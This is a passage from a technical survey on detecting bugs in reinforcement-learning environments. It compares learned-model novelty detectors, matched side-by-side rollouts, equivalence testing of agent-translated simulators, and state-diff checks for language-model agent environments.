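| Image split vertically | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Jump after a freeze | 93.8% | 99.9% |
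| Visual artefact | 85.4% | 99.1% |
| Frozen image | 0.01% | 1.8% |

S3N fails on frozen images because the distance from a frame to itself is always zero, the lowest possible score. An AUC this close to zero also means that nearly every normal transition scored higher, so checking for identical frames would have caught the freezes in these games. That check would cause false alarms in a game like Taxi, where the picture correctly stays the same when the taxi drives into a wall.

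S3N receives neither actions nor rewards, so it must miss some other bugs too. If a bug swaps the left and right controls, the paddle still moves smoothly and every pair of frames could also occur in the correct game, so the bug can't be detected without knowing the action. S3N also can't detect a wrong reward unless the score appears on the screen. It would miss both bugs in the five-cell corridor, because bug A leaves the agent where it was, which gives a distance of zero, and bug B changes only the reward. The distance is also the same in both directions, so S3N can't detect a game that runs backwards. Wilkins and colleagues suggest that adding actions might help with frozen and reversed frames.

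### World of Bugs

Two of the three researchers later described the bugs in that dataset as "artificial and unrealistic". *World of Bugs* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2022) introduced a Unity-based 3D test bed with more realistic bugs. The agent has a first-person view, and a second camera marks the pixels that a bug affects, providing labels for training and testing. The bugs include missing textures, holes in the floor and objects that the player can walk through. One level has a lift shaft in which the agent can get stuck.

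*Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2022) uses an autoencoder trained on 300,000 frames from a version of the game without bugs, and scores each frame by its reconstruction error. The AUC was 98.3% for missing textures and 98.1% for boundary holes, but only 74.2% for walking through objects. When the player is inside an object, the game doesn't draw the object's inner faces, so the frame shows an ordinary background. The evidence is in the transition, when the player crosses a surface that should be solid, so a model that learns from sequences may do better.

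Wilkins and Stathis also point out that developers rarely have a bug-free version to train on. They suggest comparing successive versions of a game and having a person decide whether each difference is a new feature, a fix or a bug. Every detector in this section needs that decision because it finds novelty, meaning a departure from what its model learned, and novelty is a bug only if nobody intended the change.

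### A limit computed from the world model

A world model can include the actions and history that S3N lacks. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector on DreamerV2, a system that learns a world model from images and trains its agent inside that model. DreamerV2 keeps a summary h of past images and actions. From this history and the current image x, it computes a probability distribution over latent states z. The detector compares four such distributions, using an empty history h₀ where it leaves the past out:

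- p(z | h, x) uses the history and the image.
- p(z | h) uses only the history, so it is the model's prediction before the image arrives.
- p(z | h₀, x) uses only the image.
- p(z | h₀) uses neither.

The detector measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first distribution to each of the other three. Call the results D_history, D_image and D_neither. A frame counts as normal if

D_history ≤ D_neither − D_image

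The left side is the surprise, which is how much the image changes the prediction the model made from history. The right side is how much the image alone improves on a guess made without any information. In a familiar environment, the surprise should be small and the improvement large.

Suppose the latent state records which of eight positions a ball is in, and the model gives one position a probability of 1 when it has both the history and the image. Each divergence is then −ln p, where p is the probability that the other distribution gives to that position. Suppose also that with neither the history nor the image, the model gives each position a probability of 0.125, so D_neither is 2.08.

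| Event | p from history | p from image | D_history | D_neither − D_image | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moves as predicted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 1.86 | Normal |
| Ball passes through a wall | 0.01 | 0.8 | 4.61 | 1.86 | Novel |
| Colours change, ball moves as predicted | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.92 | Novel |
| Ball launches in a random direction | 0.125 | 0.8 | 2.08 | 1.86 | Novel |

In the third row, the image alone gives a worse prediction than no information, so the right side is negative. A divergence can't be negative, so the detector always flags such a frame. The last row is a false alarm. The launch is correct, but the history can't predict its direction better than a blind guess. A real model may guess less evenly than this example assumes, which could make the limit looser.

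The tester doesn't have to set a threshold because the model recomputes the right side for every frame. Zollicoffer and colleagues regard this as essential, since choosing a threshold by hand requires some idea of how large the unknown changes will be. But the rule doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. Its derivation assumes a well-trained model, and early in training the detector flags everything. They also note that the divergence is not a true distance, so a frame can break the rule without any novelty. A tester would still have to measure false alarms in the reference environment.

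### False alarms and delays

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the rule in DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door, as well as in four Atari games and on four simulated robots, which the agent observed through a camera. They trained an agent in each normal environment, then changed the environment and recorded 300 episodes without retraining the agent.

The new rule was compared with two detectors whose thresholds were tuned for each environment. The first, RIQN, is Danesh and Fern's recurrent detector combined with CUSUM. The second, PP-Mare, uses the same world model as the new rule, but compares the image the model predicts from history with the image it reconstructs after receiving the real one.

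In every unchanged environment, the false-alarm rate was at most 1% for the new rule and at most 4% for PP-Mare. RIQN's rate was 17% to 43% on the Atari games and 52% in DoorKey.

The next table gives average detection delays, in steps, for some of the changes. The last column is the AUC of the new rule's surprise score.

| Environment and change | New rule | PP-Mare | RIQN | AUC, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
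| DoorKey: movement controls reversed | ≤ 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 99.1% |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 | ≥ 99% |
| Kangaroo: hardest difficulty | ≤ 0.01 | 42.5 | 94.2 | ≥ 99% |
| Seaquest: gravity grows stronger | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 | 94.9% |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 | 70.8% |
| Walking robot: much more friction | 5.9 | 2.0 | 13.6 | ≥ 99% |
| Four-legged robot: stiffer joints | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 | 50.7% |

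The new rule detected the reversed controls almost at once, although S3N would miss them. It also quickly detected changes visible in a single image. It was less consistent at detecting changes in physics. The friction change was easy to detect, but the surprise score was no better than guessing for the stiffer joints. This detector could therefore miss a wrong constant in a physics engine.

A detector that raises alarms most of the time will usually raise one soon after a change, so a short delay can be misleading if the false-alarm rate is high. On the simulated cart-pole, RIQN took 2 to 6 steps on average to detect a change, compared with 3 to 52 for the new rule, but RIQN's false-alarm rate was as high as 68%.

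The Kangaroo result shows why a detected change may not be a bug. The hardest difficulty was new to the agent, so the detector correctly flagged it, but a designer may have included it on purpose.

The detector can also flag unchanged parts of the environment that were rare in its model's training data. In one test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a small grid world and counted only interactions with that goal as novel. The rule's accuracy was 49%. During training, the agent had always started on the left and had rarely looked back at the door, so the rule flagged the door's far side as novel. Accuracy rose to 91% after the agent trained from both sides.

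The rule's usefulness also depends on the type of world model. On three Freeway changes, its AUC was 68% to 88% with IRIS, a transformer-based model, and over 98% with DreamerV2. The rule can't be used with a diffusion model that generates images directly, because there are no latent states to compare. Zollicoffer and colleagues used PP-Mare instead, with an AUC of about 98%.

No version of the rule detects a bug that affects only the reward. DreamerV2 predicts rewards but doesn't receive them as input, so a wrong reward leaves all four distributions unchanged. To find such bugs, a tester has to compare the predicted and actual rewards separately.

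### Prediction errors on simulated and real robots

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, made both comparisons with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. At each step, the world model predicts the next 16 observations and rewards without receiving any of the real ones. Once those steps have passed, the detector averages the absolute errors:

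e_obs(t) = (1/16) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

e_rew(t) = (1/16) Σᵢ |r̂ₜ₊ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ|

Predicting this far ahead can help with slow faults, but the score for each step arrives 16 steps late.

In one simulation, Domberg and Schildbach raised gravity by 50% while a two-legged robot was walking. The robot fell to its knees, and both errors rose. In another, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow joint while the arm was holding a ball at a target. The observation error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had already peaked at about 1.5 while the undamaged arm was picking up the ball. With a fixed threshold on this error, a tester would either miss the faulty elbow or get a false alarm from the normal pick-up.

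The elbow's rotation speed showed the fault more clearly than the average did. Domberg and Schildbach found other changes that were visible in individual variables but lost in the noise of the average. They suggest monitoring variables separately or in groups, because a local fault tends to cause large errors in a few variables, while a global change such as altered gravity causes small errors in many.

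They also flew a 600-gram quadcopter around the corners of a one-metre square, first in simulation and then in reality. In simulation, a sudden push raised the observation error from below 0.25 to over 0.5. In the real flight, they hit the drone with a broomstick, and the error again peaked clearly. The reward error rose slightly in simulation but fell slightly in reality, because the reward depended on where the drone was relative to its next waypoint. These results are traces of individual runs, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

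Neither the push nor the broomstick was a bug in the environment. Someone testing the simulator against the real drone would be more interested in a smaller error in the predictions of vertical speed, which were consistently off throughout the real flight, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. Domberg and Schildbach conclude that their method can detect an abnormal situation but not interpret it.

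### Which detectors catch changed dynamics

Mittag and colleagues' OOD-RL-Bench results allow a more systematic comparison of faults, although the detectors received Lunar Lander's state as eight numbers instead of images. Faults in the recorded observations were mostly easy to find. A detector based on summary statistics of recent steps had an AUC of at least 99.8% for sensor noise, missing readings and shuffled readings, and raised an alarm within one step on average.

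Changes in the dynamics and delayed readings were harder to detect. The table gives the detector with the highest AUC for each fault. The last column is the share of correct steps that detector would flag if the tester lowered the threshold enough to catch 95% of the steps labelled faulty.

| Fault | Best detector | AUC | Average delay, of 334 steps | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
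| Every change of state enlarged | PEDM | 92.7% | 297 | 17% |
| Enlargement grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 86.9% | 326 | 49% |
| Engine command gets stuck | Kernel density | 91.9% | 45 | 51% |
| Observations arrive late | PEDM | 69.7% | 323 | 85% |
| Changes enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 63.6% | 334 | 88% |

PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, did best on all three faults that change the size of a transition. The kernel density detector did best on the stuck engine because the wrong thrust soon carried the lander into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues caution that detecting these states doesn't identify the cause, so a tester would still have to trace the fault to the engine command.

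A detector should need the action to find the fault in the last row. The statistics detector had an AUC of 48.9% on this fault and CUSUM had 47.0%, both no better than guessing. PEDM receives the action but did only slightly better. Part of the reason is that the benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as faulty, even when the main engine is off and the transition is correct. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that found every altered transition and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. PEDM's low AUC is therefore weak evidence that it failed to recognise the altered transitions.

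Comparing steps from different times can make a detector look much better than it is. One detector in the benchmark measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its AUC was 90.1% when Mittag and colleagues compared steps before and after the fault, but 53.9% when they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run. Its scores rise late in an episode whether or not there is a fault. The results come from one environment and one trained agent, so the ranking of detectors may differ elsewhere.

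### Finding the errors that cost reward

Once a detector has flagged many steps, a developer may want to know which of them lowered the agent's score. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues address a related problem, finding which of a world model's errors cause an agent trained in it to do worse in the real environment. They look for faults in the model, whereas a bug tester assumes the reference is correct.

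The method records a run in the real environment, then replays it, replacing some transitions and rewards with the world model's. If replacing a step restores the lost reward, the difference between the environment and the model at that step helped cause the loss. Once the replay leaves the recorded path, the model supplies all further steps, because the recording doesn't contain the real environment's responses to the new states.

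In the corridor with both bugs and a limit of four steps, the agent that always moves right earns 0 instead of 1. If the reference supplies step 3 in the replay, the agent gets past bug A and earns 1. Replacing any other single step leaves the score at 0, so step 3 accounts for the whole loss. This method attributes none of the loss to bug B because the recorded run never reached it.

Several errors can also combine to cause a loss. The method therefore uses Shapley values, which average the effect of replacing one step over different sets of other replaced steps. Trying every set would take 2ᵀ replays for T steps. Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting the run in half, measuring the effect of each part, discarding parts with almost no effect and splitting the rest again.

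They tested three kinds of error, using the unchanged game as the "world model" and an altered copy as the "real" environment:

- In Pong, the screen sometimes went black. Fifteen blackouts lowered the agent's score from 21 to 15, but the method traced the whole loss to two of them. One occurred at step 536, although the agent didn't lose the point until about step 600.
- In the platform game CoinRun, collecting a coin sometimes gave a reward of −10. The images didn't change.
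- In another version of CoinRun, wind sometimes pushed the agent to the left during a jump.

In all three cases, removing the errors the method ranked highest restored all of the lost score. For 1,000 steps of Pong, the method needed 148 replays, while the same calculation without repeated halving did not succeed within 5,000. In a small grid world, the method found planted penalties in runs of up to one million steps.

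The method replaces the transition and reward together, so it finds the important step but doesn't classify the error. A tester can classify it by comparing what the two programs returned at that step. The error is in the reward function if only the reward differs, in the physics if the agent's true position differs, and in the observation if the position matches but the image doesn't. This comparison requires access to the underlying state as well as the image.

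For bug testing, the unchanged game can serve as the reference and the altered copy as the test environment. However, the tester must be able to continue the reference from states in the recorded run, which Nie and colleagues assume is impossible. The method also works best when a few steps cause most of the loss. A wrong friction constant may affect every step, so there would be no small set of steps to find. If one error raises the score and another nearby lowers it, their effects may cancel, and the method may discard both.

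### Changed verdicts behind a stable accuracy

Developers also revise world models and the code that tests them, and overall accuracy can hide the effects of these changes. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, using 506 pairs of videos. A world model had to pick the physically possible video in each pair. The other showed something impossible, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. Huo and colleagues ran each test in four settings, took the majority verdict and left out ties when calculating accuracy.

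Two revisions to the test code for V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, changed its results without changing the model itself. The first fixed a bug that had averaged empty padding into the scores. Accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but the results of 11 tests changed, six for the better and five for the worse. The second changed how much earlier video the scoring used. Accuracy rose to 51.1%, but the results of 214 tests changed, 114 of them for the worse. Accuracy rose even though the number of correct majority verdicts fell from 228 to 226, because more ties reduced the number of tests that counted from 470 to 442.

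These experiments changed only the test code, but a new version of the model could have the same effect. A tester who updates a bug detector should therefore rerun it on saved recordings from known correct and broken environments, and compare the verdicts one by one. Accuracy alone can hide changes, because it stays the same if the new version misses one bug that the old one caught but stops raising one false alarm.

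## Running the reference and the test environment side by side

A tester who can control the reference environment closely may not need a learned model. The tester resets the reference and the test environment with the same random seed, sends both the same actions and compares what they return at every step. If the seed fixes everything random in both programs, the distance-to-self is zero, so the step threshold can also be zero and every mismatch is a real difference.

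In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts in cell 1 and moves right gets identical outputs for two steps. On the third, the reference returns cell 4 and the program with bug A returns cell 3. This first mismatch identifies the exact state and action where the programs differ. Later mismatches are less informative, because the two runs are now in different cells and would return different outputs even if everything else were correct. A tester who can set the state can avoid this problem by copying the reference's state into the test environment after each step. The next comparison then starts from cell 4 in both programs and exposes bug B, the reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

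### What a matched run requires

A shared seed helps only if both programs use their random numbers in the same way. If one program draws the wind before the starting position and the other draws it after, the same seed produces different episodes even though both programs are correct. Similarly, in the molecular simulation library TorchSim, changing which systems run together in a batch changes the random numbers each one receives, so the trajectories diverge, according to its documentation. Programs in different languages also often have different random number generators. The tester can sometimes generate the numbers once and feed them to both programs.

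Making a simulator repeatable can take a lot of work. *NetForge RL* (2026) describes a cyber-defence simulator in which each episode has its own random generator, and a reset reseeds every component that carries information from step to step. Even the timestamps in the simulated logs come from the seed instead of the computer's clock. Automatic tests compare new runs with a saved fingerprint and check that two copies running alternately in one process don't affect each other.

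Results can also depend on hardware. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* says rigid-body simulations give identical results on the same hardware and software version, but rounding can change those results on other hardware. For cloth and soft bodies, the underlying physics engine doesn't guarantee repeatable results even on the same hardware and software version.

The copied state also has to be complete. The *Simulation* section of the MuJoCo physics engine's documentation explains that two simulations with the same full state give identical output. That state includes the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver uses as its first guess. Leaving them out has almost no effect on one step, but the small differences grow exponentially, as they did in the double-pendulum audit.

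Two different physics engines are poorly suited to this method, even when they start from the same state. *PHYFU* (2023) rejected the comparison after a preliminary study because engines may model an elastic material differently or use different methods to solve the equations. For example, one common method gradually removes energy from the simulated system, while another preserves it.

*PHYFU* instead tests each engine against expected physical behaviour. For example, two runs that start in clearly different states should not end in nearly the same one. Across four engines, 5,932 of 80,000 test inputs broke such a rule, either in the motion or in the gradients the engines compute for training, although 341 of these may be false alarms. The Nimble engine applied impulses twice to objects that collided simultaneously. A faithful copy of Nimble would do the same, so running the two side by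 side would not expose this bug.

The tester first has to switch off intentional differences between the two environments. For example, EnvPool provides fast versions of Gymnasium's robot environments, and its *Mujoco (gym)* documents a setting that restores the observations of versions before v5. Gou and Lu note that EnvPool's tests make the comparison before training, so they don't cover faults that arise during a run.

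### Translating five environments

Coding agents, language models that write and run programs, have made side-by-side checks more important because they can rewrite a whole environment cheaply. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, used agents to produce fast versions of five environments:

- PokeJAX reproduces Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code.
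- EmuRust reproduces a Game Boy emulator.
- HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot, rewritten from MuJoCo.
- TCGJax is a Pokémon card game. The reference is a slower program built from rules on the web.
- Pong was already highly optimised, which made it a simple test case.

Training in PokeJAX ran about 22,000 times faster than in the original, while the emulator sped up by a factor of only 1.5. The agents' work cost between $0.05 and about $6 per environment.

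Karten and colleagues call a translation equivalent if it returns the same observations, rewards and episode endings as the reference for any seed and any sequence of actions. Nobody can test every sequence, so they check each translation at four levels:

1. Component tests check individual parts, such as one processor instruction.
2. Interaction tests check whether the parts work together.
3. Rollout comparison runs whole episodes in both environments with matched seeds and actions, and compares the outputs at every step.
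4. Policy transfer trains an agent in one environment and scores it in both, then repeats this with the environments swapped.

If the program fails at any level, the coding agent has to repair it. All five translations passed the rollout comparison on 100 episodes. The four games had to match exactly, and HalfCheetah's outputs could differ by at most 0.001.

That tolerance is strict for rewards. An error of 0.0009 in every reward would pass, but it would add only 0.9 to the return over 1,000 steps. For the robot's movements, the effect depends on how the tester runs the comparison. If a bug turns a joint 0.0009 too far at every step and the errors add up, comparing whole runs exposes it on the second step. If the tester instead copied the reference's state into the test environment after each step, the error would never exceed 0.001 and the bug would pass. But comparing whole runs also lets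 harmless rounding differences grow, so a correct translation could fail. Four of HalfCheetah's 140 component and regression tests fail, which Karten and colleagues attribute to the translation's lower numerical precision. They don't explain five failures among 95 tests for PokeJAX.

One hundred matching episodes also can't rule out rare bugs. PokeJAX has 1,370 move effects, and a bug in a rare one appears only when a player uses it. Component tests can call each move directly. In PokeJAX they caught 68% of the bugs, interaction tests caught 24%, and rollouts caught the remaining 8%.

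### Why a rollout doesn't locate the fault

Karten and colleagues also had an agent translate HalfCheetah using only end-to-end tests. After 42 rounds of repair, it had no working version. With all the levels of testing, the translation succeeded in five rounds. One bug that the agent using only end-to-end tests could not isolate was a wrong sign in the Coriolis force, which arises when connected parts of a body rotate together.

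The simulator calculates the accelerations a of the joints from

M a + c = τ

where M describes how mass is distributed, τ contains the motor and contact forces, and c contains the Coriolis force and gravity. Take a simplified leg with two joints, in which only the lower one is moving. Let the Coriolis force be 0.3 on the upper joint and 0 on the lower one, and let M have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). Reversing the sign changes the force on the upper joint by 0.6. Solving for a spreads this over the whole leg, making the upper joint's acceleration wrong by 0.3 and the lower joint's by −0.3.

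A rollout shows two wrong accelerations, but an error in M or in the contact forces could produce the same pattern. The first step may match the reference, because the Coriolis force is zero while the robot is at rest. Soon afterwards, a foot touches the ground at the wrong moment, and the contact forces are wrong too. The agent restructured the code and added patches to stabilise the motion, but neither change corrected the sign.

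A component test avoids the ambiguity by calculating the force c alone for a chosen pose and velocity. Karten and colleagues checked that the matrix M was symmetric, as it must be, and that c had a plausible size. Comparing c with the reference's value would be a stronger test, because reversing one of the forces that make up c can leave the size of the total unchanged.

Comparing 42 rounds with five somewhat exaggerates the advantage of the full set of tests. The failed attempt cost $0.17 for 42 rounds and the successful one $0.82 for five, so each round of the successful attempt cost about 40 times as much. The agent with only end-to-end tests might have succeeded with the same budget, though its repairs showed no sign of getting closer to the cause. On Pong, which has no complicated physics, it needed 15 rounds, compared with 13 for the agent with the full set. Karten and colleagues made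 this comparison only on these two environments.

### Testing for equivalence

Policy transfer produces average scores, which vary by chance, so a tester needs a rule for deciding whether two averages are close enough. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it assumes there is no difference, and a few noisy episodes will rarely provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often treat a nonsignificant result as proof that an effect is absent.

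Karten and colleagues use two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST. The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the next step as assuming that a difference of at least this size exists, first in one direction and then in the other, and trying to refute both assumptions. For a measured difference D with standard error SE, the tester calculates

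t₁ = (Δ − D) / SE,  t₂ = (Δ + D) / SE

and declares the environments equivalent only if both values are large enough. With ten differences and a 5% error rate, each must exceed about 1.83. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence. Noisy data increase SE and make both values smaller, so a tester who runs too few episodes will usually fail to show equivalence.

The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten seeds for some of the transfer results. HalfCheetah's reference here is MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. PokeJAX's scores are win rates against a simple opponent.

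| Environment | Agent trained in | Score in translation | Score in reference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Reference | 1,398 ± 497 | 1,389 ± 511 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah | Translation | 1,026 ± 636 | 1,133 ± 562 | 100 |
| PokeJAX | Reference | 31.3% ± 0.7 | 31.3% ± 0.7 | 2 points |
| PokeJAX | Translation | 40.6% ± 0.3 | 40.6% ± 0.3 | 2 points |

Karten and colleagues mark all four rows as equivalent, but the second row can't pass the test they describe. Its averages differ by 107, which is more than the margin. With D = −107, t₂ is −7 / SE, which is negative however small the standard error is.

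The first row has a difference of 9, but whether it passes depends on how Karten and colleagues paired the scores. If they treated the two sets of ten scores as independent, the standard error would be about 225, and the row would need a margin of about 400 to pass. Comparing each agent with itself removes most of the variation between good and bad agents. The row then passes if the standard deviation of the ten individual differences is below about 157, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the published figures.

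A margin of 100 is 7% of the score in the first row and about 10% in the second, so even a valid pass could miss a bug that changed an agent's score by several per cent. Missing such a bug might be acceptable for training, where a new seed changes the score by about 500, but not for a benchmark on which researchers report improvements of 5%. Lakens recommends fixing the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. Karten and colleagues list their margins without explaining how they chose them.

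The transfer test also misses part of the gap between the two simulators, which they define as the difference in policy quality that results from training in one instead of the other. Measuring this requires comparing agents trained in each simulator in the same environment. When tested in MJX, HalfCheetah agents trained in the translation scored 256 points lower than agents trained in MJX. Scores vary so much between seeds that this could be chance, but the data also can't rule out a gap of several hundred points.

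For PokeJAX, agents trained in the translation won 40.6% of battles and agents trained in the original won 31.3%, although each group scored the same in both programs. If the ten seeds represent separately trained agents, chance can't explain the nine-point gap. A bug could have caused it, but so could a difference in the amount or arrangement of training, and the matching scores within each group don't show which.

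### Equal returns from different transitions

Two environments can give an agent the same average return even if their rules differ, because the agent may never reach the faulty state or two errors may cancel. Suppose a corridor should give a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, but the faulty version gives 0.5 for entering cell 4 and 0.5 for entering cell 5. An agent that always moves right gets a total return of 1 in both versions, but a matched rollout would expose the wrong reward as soon as the agent entered cell 4.

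An agent trained in the faulty corridor may learn to step back and forth between cells 3 and 4, earning 0.5 on every second step. The same behaviour earns nothing in the reference, so comparing the two can reveal the bug. Policy transfer therefore works best in both directions, since an agent trained only in the reference has had no chance to learn to exploit the other program's bugs. Karten and colleagues also note that stronger agents reach states that weak ones never visit, so they recommend repeating the test as training improves.

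*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the general point precise. Let v be a function that assigns a number to every state. For a given policy, the Bellman update of v is

E[r + γ v(s′)]

the expected reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states. Two environments are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if all these updates agree.

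In the earlier example, a piece should move by +1 or −1 with equal chance, but in the faulty version it never moves. Neither version gives any reward. With v(x) = x, the average of v over next states is x in both versions, so comparing the averages doesn't reveal the fault. With v(x) = x², the average is x² + 1 in the reference and x² in the faulty version. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) cites a proof that only an environment identical to the reference agrees with it on every policy and every function. A smaller set of policies and functions can leave more wrong environments undetected, and policy transfer checks only the average return of a few policies.

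### Copying a game without copying every step

Some translations can't pass a matched rollout by design. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a standard collection of Atari games, runs the original programs in an emulator. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes new versions of 45 of these games, written from scratch to run on graphics processors. These versions generate random numbers differently and calculate positions with decimal fractions instead of the original's counters. Delfosse and colleagues say such details are enough to prevent trained agents from transferring directly, so they aim for games that are as hard to learn as the originals and reward the same behaviour.

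Delfosse and colleagues validate each game in four stages. First, a language-model agent writes a specification from ALE's documentation and the original manuals, covering the controls, rules, scoring and end of the game. Second, another agent looks for the code that implements each rule and lists any code that matches no rule. Third, human experts check the matches and play both versions side by side to decide whether the unexplained code belongs there. Finally, the researchers train standard agents on both versions and compare their learning curves.

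Their worked example is Frostbite, in which the player jumps across ice floes to collect 15 blocks for an igloo. Pressing the fire button reverses a row of floes and normally removes one block. The second agent found that the new version removed no block once the igloo was complete, a rule missing from the specification. Experts then played the original and found that it behaved the same way. The specification was therefore incomplete, and a tester who relied on it would have wrongly changed a faithful copy. Delfosse and colleagues don't report how many real bugs the process found, so the example doesn't show how many it might miss.

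Delfosse and colleagues' learning curves are a looser check than Karten and colleagues' margins. On 15 games, with three seeds each, they found similar curves and final returns "in the same order of magnitude", so scores could still differ widely. Three seeds are also few for comparing averages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a finding that with five runs per game on one Atari benchmark, a change that only adds noise appears beneficial about half the time. Agents also learned the same shortcuts in both versions of some games, such as Kangaroo, which is better evidence that the rewards and obstacles match.

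Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that JAXtari may still differ from the original games in timing, collisions and rare situations. They advise against treating it as an exact substitute, so scores from the two shouldn't appear on the same leaderboard.

### When a learned model still helps

A learned model is most useful when the tester can't make two runs start under the same conditions, as in Nie and colleagues' classroom setting. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports the same limitation in its evaluation in the Bullet environments, and recommends comparing averages over seeds instead of individual runs. The tester can still use a learned model to compare individual steps.

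Speed is a weaker reason to use a learned model than it used to be. In training, Pokémon Showdown ran at 681 steps per second, so a million steps took about 25 minutes. The tester would have to repeat such runs for every new sequence of actions, whereas a model trained once on recordings can check many test environments. But if the source code is available, a coding agent may produce a fast translation for a few dollars. After checking the translation against the slow original, the tester can use it as an exact reference for new states, which a learned model can't provide.

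If the reference is closed-source, the tester can't translate it or test its components, but can still run matched rollouts as long as the program accepts a seed and actions. If the reference runs on someone else's server and other users keep changing its state, the tester may have to learn its behaviour from recordings.

Sometimes only recordings of the reference environment survive. *Minari* (2026) describes a library of reinforcement-learning datasets. To help prevent this loss, the library stores the environment's specification, its seeds and any wrappers (added code that changes its behaviour) with the data. Dataset creators can also record the required software versions. A user can then rebuild the original environment and run it beside a new one.

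If the reference can no longer be run, its logs may still be enough for a direct comparison. If they contain full states and the tester can put the test environment into those states, the tester can replay each recorded action and check whether the result matches the log. This tests only the recorded transitions. A learned model can also predict what the reference would have done for other transitions, but the tester can't collect more reference data to improve those predictions.

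## Environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents mostly work in websites, terminals and business software, where the state consists of text, files and databases. If a tester can run a correct copy of such a program, a side-by-side comparison works much as it does for games. Often no correct copy is available, but if recordings of one exist, a model trained on them could stand in for the correct copy, as HoareLSTM does for Bounce. This requires a model that predicts the next state accurately and a way to measure the difference between two states, which are both harder to get for software than for Bounce.

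### Hidden states and open-ended actions

A terminal shows only the text that the last command printed, which may reveal little of the state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The command prints nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should return an error. If a bug leaves the file in place, the output looks correct until the agent tries to read the file, perhaps many steps later. It is better to compare the stored state as well as the printed text, because inspecting the files after each command reveals the bug at once.

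The tester also can't try every action. The five-cell corridor has two moves per cell, but in a terminal an action is anything the agent can type. Even a shop with a single ordering function, 1,000 products and quantities from 1 to 10 allows 10,000 orders from one state. Most of these should behave alike, so the tester can group them (enough stock, too little stock, unknown product) and try a few from each group, at the risk of missing a bug that affects one product. Concentrating on actions that change stored data also helps. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the generated websites it studied, most steps only navigated, scrolled or filled in text, and few wrote to the database.

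Rewards usually come from a grader at the end of the task. The tester can compare two graders by running both on the same saved final states, including some from wrong solutions. As the benchmark audits showed, the official grader may be faulty, so agreement with it is weak evidence that a reward is right.

### A state difference in place of a norm

The difference between two ball positions is a meaningful distance, but text has no obvious equivalent. "Order placed" and "Order not placed" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while "Order placed" and "Your purchase is complete" use different words and mean the same thing. Screenshots have a similar problem. *Code2World* (2026), which describes a model that predicts an app's next screen, finds ordinary image-similarity scores insufficient because they compare pixels rather than check whether a click had the right effect.

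A better option is to compare the changes that an action makes to the stored data. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, do this to score predictions. For a state s before a call and a state s′ after it, they compute a list of changes, Diff(s, s′), in which each entry adds, modifies or deletes the value at a named place. A bug tester can use the same kind of list. Suppose a shop has five mugs in stock and an agent orders two, but the test environment has a bug and fails to reduce the stock:

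| Field | Before | After, reference | After, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of mugs | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Order 1001, product | none | mug | mug |
| Order 1001, quantity | none | 2 | 2 |
| Order 1001, time | none | 12:00:01 | 12:00:04 |

Both shops display "Order placed", so comparing the messages reveals nothing. If the tester saved each database as text and counted differing characters, the wrong stock and the harmless difference in time would count equally, as one character each. Because every change has a name, the tester can treat them differently and define the distance as

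d(s, a) = number of fields whose changes differ, leaving out fields that may vary

Here d = 1, and the mismatch is in the stock. The grader might never expose this bug, because if it computes the expected database by replaying the correct solution in the same faulty shop, that database will also list five mugs.

If the tester leaves a field out of the comparison, bugs in that field go unnoticed. For example, an order dated 1970 would pass if the tester ignored all times. It is safer to check that the time falls between the start and end of the call. If order numbers are random, the tester can match orders by their contents. The tester should also compare parsed values instead of raw text, since formatting can vary. In *EnvSimBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exactly reproduced only 15% of the responses to failed calls, mostly because it returned the bare message without the surrounding data structure,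 but it correctly predicted the stored state after every failed call.

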